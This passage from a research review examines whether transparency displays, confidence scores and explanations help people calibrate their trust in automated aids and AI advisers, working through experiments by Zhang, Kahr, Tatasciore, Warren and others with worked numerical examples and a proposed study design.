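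How much a display helps also depends on the operator's state. An operator who distrusts the robot may put on heavy armour when light armour would do, and more information might change their mind. One who trusts the robot too much may need a reason to stop and look. If the operator is already overloaded, the display may only cause a delay.

After each decision, Akash and colleagues use the participant's choice and response time to update their estimate of whether trust and workload are low or high. A control policy then sets the next recommendation's transparency to the level that should lead to the best performance. They compared three such policies with a non-adaptive aid in an experiment, and concluded that adjusting transparency in this way can optimise the combined performance of the person and the aid.

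This goal differs from helping trust settle, because the policy would let trust keep changing if that made searches faster. The policy also keeps changing what the operator has to learn about. For example, an operator might come to trust a robot that shows its reasons, then stop seeing those reasons once the software classifies their trust as high.

Still, the model's numbers are enough to test whether transparency makes trust settle faster. Let p be the chance that a person with low trust moves to high trust on one trial, and q the chance of the opposite move, both averaged over the robot's successes and failures. The share of people with high trust settles at p/(p + q), and the gap from that level is multiplied by 1 − p − q on every trial.

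Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.1. High trust settles at 75% of people, and the starting gap shrinks to less than a tenth of its size within five trials. If transparency raises p to 0.5 by helping people gain trust, the final level rises to 83% and the gap shrinks that much in three trials. If it instead lowers q to 0.05 by making people less likely to lose trust, the final level rises to 86%, but the gap takes six trials to shrink that much. In a study that measured only the level of trust, both changes would look like a success, even though the second slows learning.

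Akash and colleagues estimated these chances separately for each level of transparency, so comparing the sums of p and q would directly test whether transparency speeds up calibration. The answer would be less certain because every participant searched 15 buildings at each of the three levels, and what they learned from one robot may have affected how quickly they came to trust the next.

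## Do explanations and confidence scores speed up calibration to AI advice?

Operator displays usually describe a machine or its surroundings, whereas AI advisers more often give a confidence score or reasons with each answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, an early experiment on both, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people decide which predictions to trust, while explanations had no detectable effect. Few researchers have since tracked how trust changes from one decision to the next both with and without explanations, so there is better evidence on whether scores and explanations improve calibration than on whether they speed it up.

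### Confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to guess whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status, and, for each fact, how many out of ten people who shared it earned above the threshold. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. In each of these, they made a prediction, saw some information from an AI, and chose whether to use their own prediction or the AI's. They then learned whether each prediction was right. Participants earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

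Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the AI is right about similar people. The scores were accurate. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, so participants saw low-confidence predictions more often than they would have in a random sample.

Without a confidence score, people chose the AI's prediction about equally often at all five confidence levels. With a score, they chose it more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, and there was little difference below that. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to use the AI's prediction before seeing it.

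Zhang and colleagues pooled the 40 cases, so their results don't show how soon the score began to help. It could have helped from the first case, because its meaning is clear from its wording. Learning from experience alone seems to be much slower. By the end, people without a score had seen the outcomes of 60 cases, including practice, yet on average they trusted the AI's high-confidence predictions no more than its low-confidence ones.

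The data might still show how quickly people learned to use the confidence score. The most useful participants would be those who decided without seeing the AI's prediction, because each made eight informative choices at every confidence level. Participants who saw the prediction had a real choice only when they disagreed with it. They were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, so they would have disagreed with it on about 17 of the 40 cases if their errors had been independent of the AI's. The errors overlapped, so the actual number of disagreements was even lower.

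### Why better-placed trust didn't improve decisions

The score did not make people's final answers more accurate. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so overruling it at any level would not have improved their accuracy on average. But in steam, the pump operator can do better than the light by inspecting the pump by hand, so a score that fell in steam would show when an inspection was worthwhile.

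In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about confidence. Their 131 students completed 200 missions, each time choosing between two uncrewed vehicles with advice from an aid that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This label had no overall effect on accuracy, trust, workload or decision time.

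But the students did use the label. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. In both experiments, people relied less on advice that came with low confidence, but their decisions did not become more accurate overall.

Relying less on doubtful advice can lead to more mistakes. Suppose advice labelled "somewhat confident" is right 60% of the time, and the label leads someone to reject ten pieces of it at random. On average, six of those were right and four were wrong, so the person makes two more mistakes than by accepting all ten. The label helps only if it prompts a check that can tell right advice from wrong.

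Tatasciore and colleagues describe a similar problem in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots deciding how to respond to ice on their aircraft. Seeing the aid's confidence made the pilots less likely to follow it uncritically, but many reported always disagreeing when its confidence was low, even though some of that advice was right. In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, people used an aid to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage, but none of these formats improved how people used it.

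### Explanations of single predictions

To test explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave nine more people a bar chart with each prediction. The chart showed how much each fact about an individual pushed the AI towards predicting a higher or lower income. The researchers compared this group with nine people who saw the prediction alone and nine who saw it with a confidence score.

People who saw the bar charts chose the AI's prediction about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and no more often when the AI was confident. Their final answers were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

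This is weak evidence that explanations don't work. With nine people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.4 standard deviations. The confidence score had a detectable effect in groups of this size, so the bar charts probably helped less than the score did, but they could still have had a moderate benefit that went undetected.

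Zhang and colleagues suspect that the charts did not make it obvious when the AI's confidence was low. To see this, participants had to add up the bars and notice that the total was close to zero. Suppose being married adds 30 points towards a prediction of high income for each of two people. If the other facts subtract 5 points for the first person, the AI's confidence is fairly high. If they subtract 28 for the second, its prediction is little better than a guess. Someone who looks only at the longest bar sees the same sensible reason both times.

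Explanations can also make people trust all of an AI's predictions more. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations helped people detect deception. The AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%, so almost anything that made people accept more advice would have improved their decisions. The explanations led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

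*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* found a similar problem in predictive policing. Explanations in a hybrid format raised experts' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions, and no format led to appropriate trust.

The wider evidence is mixed. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions made reliance more appropriate in seven, less appropriate in five, and had no explicit effect in six. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies, and they may not know enough to recognise a bad reason.

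### Trust over a series of legal cases

Kahr and colleagues came closer to measuring speed because they recorded trust over a series of decisions. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), people estimated the jail sentence in 20 criminal cases with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers varied whether the AI was accurate and whether its explanations were human-like or more abstract. In *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024), Kahr, Rooks and colleagues analysed how trust on one case related to trust on the next, and added a replication with comparable results. Participants estimated each jail sentence before and after seeing the advice.

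Accuracy affected both how much people trusted the AI and how that trust changed. They trusted the accurate AI more than the inaccurate one, and their trust in it rose over the 20 cases. Reliance did not decline. Human-like explanations increased reliance on the accurate AI but not on the inaccurate one.

Human-like explanations therefore raised the level of reliance, but only where more reliance was justified. This is better than the indiscriminate increase that Lai and Tan found. Perhaps an absurd sentence is easier to recognise when the argument for it sounds like something a person would say. However, both groups received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how trust would have developed without one.

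Even a steeper rise in trust would not have shown that people learned faster, because a higher final level of trust also makes the rise steeper. Suppose both groups' trust starts at 50 and has a time constant of ten cases, but human-like explanations raise its final level from 70 to 80. After 20 cases, trust has reached 67 with abstract explanations and 76 with human-like ones. A straight line through the start and end points would be about 50% steeper for the human-like group, although both groups have covered 86% of the distance to their final level.

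Kahr and colleagues also found that people's trust in earlier cases, including their cumulative experience, correlated with their trust in later ones. Earlier trust also predicted later reliance, and earlier reliance predicted later trust. These results fit models in which people carry trust forward from one trial to the next. But trust ratings will also correlate across cases without any learning if some people are more trusting than others throughout.

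Another of the group's experiments, reported in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), had 208 people judge 14 legal cases and varied when the AI made a mistake. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that a period of good performance makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

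The Beta model predicts that a late error lowers trust less than an early one, but that trust takes longer to recover. With the pump operator's starting totals of 60 and 40, and Guo and Yang's weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, an error after two good cases lowers trust by 0.19, and recovery takes seven more good cases. An error after ten good cases lowers trust by only 0.12, but recovery takes 17 more, which is more than the whole experiment contained. People who recovered sooner may have dismissed the late error as a one-off, as the passengers in the driverless pod seemed to do.

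Kahr's 2025 doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes these experiments and adds studies over longer periods. In one, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks. In another, logistics professionals described working with an AI planning tool for several years. Kahr concludes that trust and reliance change differently over time, and that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely too much or too little on the AI for a while.

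According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026), researchers have mainly tested ways of improving people's reliance on AI within single sessions, so they don't know whether the benefits last. People may learn to respond to a repeated prompt without thinking. Similarly, someone who studies confidence scores carefully for 40 cases might barely look at them by the thousandth.

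### Transparency compared with feedback about trust

A system can warn people when their trust in an aid seems wrong, instead of giving them more information about the aid. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) compared the two approaches. Participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice on missions with uncrewed vehicles, using a low-transparency display and a high-transparency one. When their trust was inappropriate, some also received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

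With the more transparent display, people used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. The feedback did not improve how accurately they used the advice or add to the benefit of transparency.

The feedback may have failed because people can know they trust an aid too much without knowing which advice to reject. If the aid is mostly reliable, someone who reacts to a warning by rejecting some of its advice at random will make more mistakes.

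A transparent display can help people find mistakes in an automated aid's advice. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the more transparent display showed how the aid had made its calculations, which conditions it had considered and how it expected those conditions to affect both plans. Students used advice more accurately and decided faster with this display. In two earlier studies, however, transparency made people more inclined to agree with advice in general, and it helped them accept right advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

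These differences in performance between the two displays do not show how soon the benefit appeared. Each participant used both displays, so researchers could measure speed only by comparing participants on the first display they used. The 2024 experiment had 100 missions with each display, which should be enough to see trust or reliance level off.

Interventions that respond to a person's trust can work if they do more than warn. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people saw reasons in favour of the advice when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by 20%. Slowing the interaction at such moments also helped, and the findings held for people working with a language model.

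Reasons against the advice give an overly trusting person something specific to check. But the method may improve decisions without calibrating trust, because the counterarguments could prevent mistakes even if the person's trust remained far too high. Researchers could test this by removing the adjustments after a few dozen decisions and seeing whether people still relied on the AI appropriately.

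### Explanations and evidence from a language model

Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose, which may help people understand an answer but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such explanations when they can also see the evidence behind an answer. In their experiment, 208 people each assessed eight claims with help from a language model that had judged each one true or false. Participants always saw the model's certainty as a number and could open the two documents it had based its answer on.

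One group received explanations of why the model reached its verdict. Another received explanations of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. A control group received neither. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

In all groups, participants most often named the documents as the most useful source, whether the model was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They also found the explanations helpful, especially when the model was right or highly confident. When an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, they turned to the documents.

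People who trusted the model more tended to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less tended to use the documents. This correlation doesn't show that explanations increase trust or that evidence reduces it. People who already distrust a model may read the documents instead of relying on its explanation, but reading the documents may also lower their trust if they find a mistake. Recording the order in which people opened documents and changed their trust could help distinguish these possibilities, though eight claims would give either effect little time to develop.

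People who can easily check the evidence may have less need to calibrate their trust in the model. In a pilot of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the model, so the researchers changed the task to make them engage with it. But checking usually takes more effort outside the laboratory. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, participants opened linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

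The documents also let people check a claim without relying on the model's explanation of its own reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reprints the fact-checking experiment, warns that such an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Documents can be wrong too, and participants tried to infer how reliable they were, although the researchers had deliberately left out their sources.

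### Two ways to read the null results

People may make little use of explanations when deciding how much to trust an AI, or the explanations researchers tested may have contained too little information about when the AI would be wrong.

De Jong cites evidence that people weigh the effort of reading an explanation against its likely benefit, which supports the view that they often make little use of explanations. Even an informative explanation won't help someone who chooses not to read it. The fact-checking results also support this view, since people preferred the documents even when an explanation had already described the conflicts between them.

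Stronger evidence suggests that the content of the explanations was the problem. Zhang and colleagues' bar charts often showed the same leading reason whether the AI was confident or not. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which an explanation revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That explanation makes it easy to see why the classifier would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. The more transparent vehicle displays also let people check the advice, and they did improve decisions.

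Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, designed an explanation that people could check in this way. They asked 196 people to rate classifiers that recognise handwritten digits. All participants saw accuracy figures, and 100 also saw maps showing how many digits each classifier was uncertain about, with examples. One classifier was uncertain about badly written digits, as it should be, while another with the same accuracy was uncertain about clear ones. Participants could judge which digits were hard to read. They rated each classifier once and made no decisions with its help, so the experiment concerns initial trust, not how quickly people learn.

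The link between explanations and the AI's errors might also be too weak for people to notice within an experiment. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and a person working alone is right 65% of the time. Some explanations contain a warning sign, such as a reason that doesn't fit the case. The person hasn't been told that the AI is less reliable when this sign appears, so they have to learn it from outcomes.

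| Wrong answers with the sign | Right answers with the sign | AI's accuracy when the sign appears | AI's accuracy when it doesn't | Best accuracy of person and AI together | Trials a perfect counter needs to notice the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 75% | 75% | There is no difference |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | 80% | 76% | About 230 |
| 80% | 20% | 43% | 92% | 83% | About 26 |

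The last column gives the number of trials needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If a sign is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, even someone who remembered every outcome would need about 230 trials to notice it, and it would then raise accuracy by only one percentage point. Participants saw only 60 cases in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 14 or 20 in the legal experiments, and eight in the fact-checking experiment.

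People can skip this counting if they understand why a sign matters, as with the snow behind the husky. They can also skip it if they have a confidence score, which shows how often similar predictions are right. This may be why the score worked in an experiment where the bar charts did not, although both contained information about the AI's certainty. For the same reason, Tomsett and colleagues' proposal to show people both the AI's reasons and its uncertainty makes sense, provided the uncertainty is accurate.

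To test this directly, researchers would first measure how much the explanations reveal by showing one group of people a set of cases with the AI's answers and explanations and asking them to guess which answers were wrong. They would then select explanations that made the errors easy to detect, and write others of the same length that gave no clue. Finally, they would randomly assign new participants to see the revealing explanations, a confidence score equally good at identifying errors, the uninformative explanations, or the AI's answer alone.

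Everyone would complete at least 100 trials and learn after each one whether the AI had been right. The researchers would measure how much more often people accepted right advice than wrong advice, and how many trials it took for that difference to level off. Other groups could do the task without that feedback, since participants in Jones and colleagues' study did not learn to tell good advisers from bad ones without it.

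If people learned to reject wrong advice sooner with revealing explanations than with uninformative ones, poor explanations would probably account for the earlier null results. If people learned quickly from the confidence score but not from revealing explanations, the problem would be that they don't use the information in explanations.
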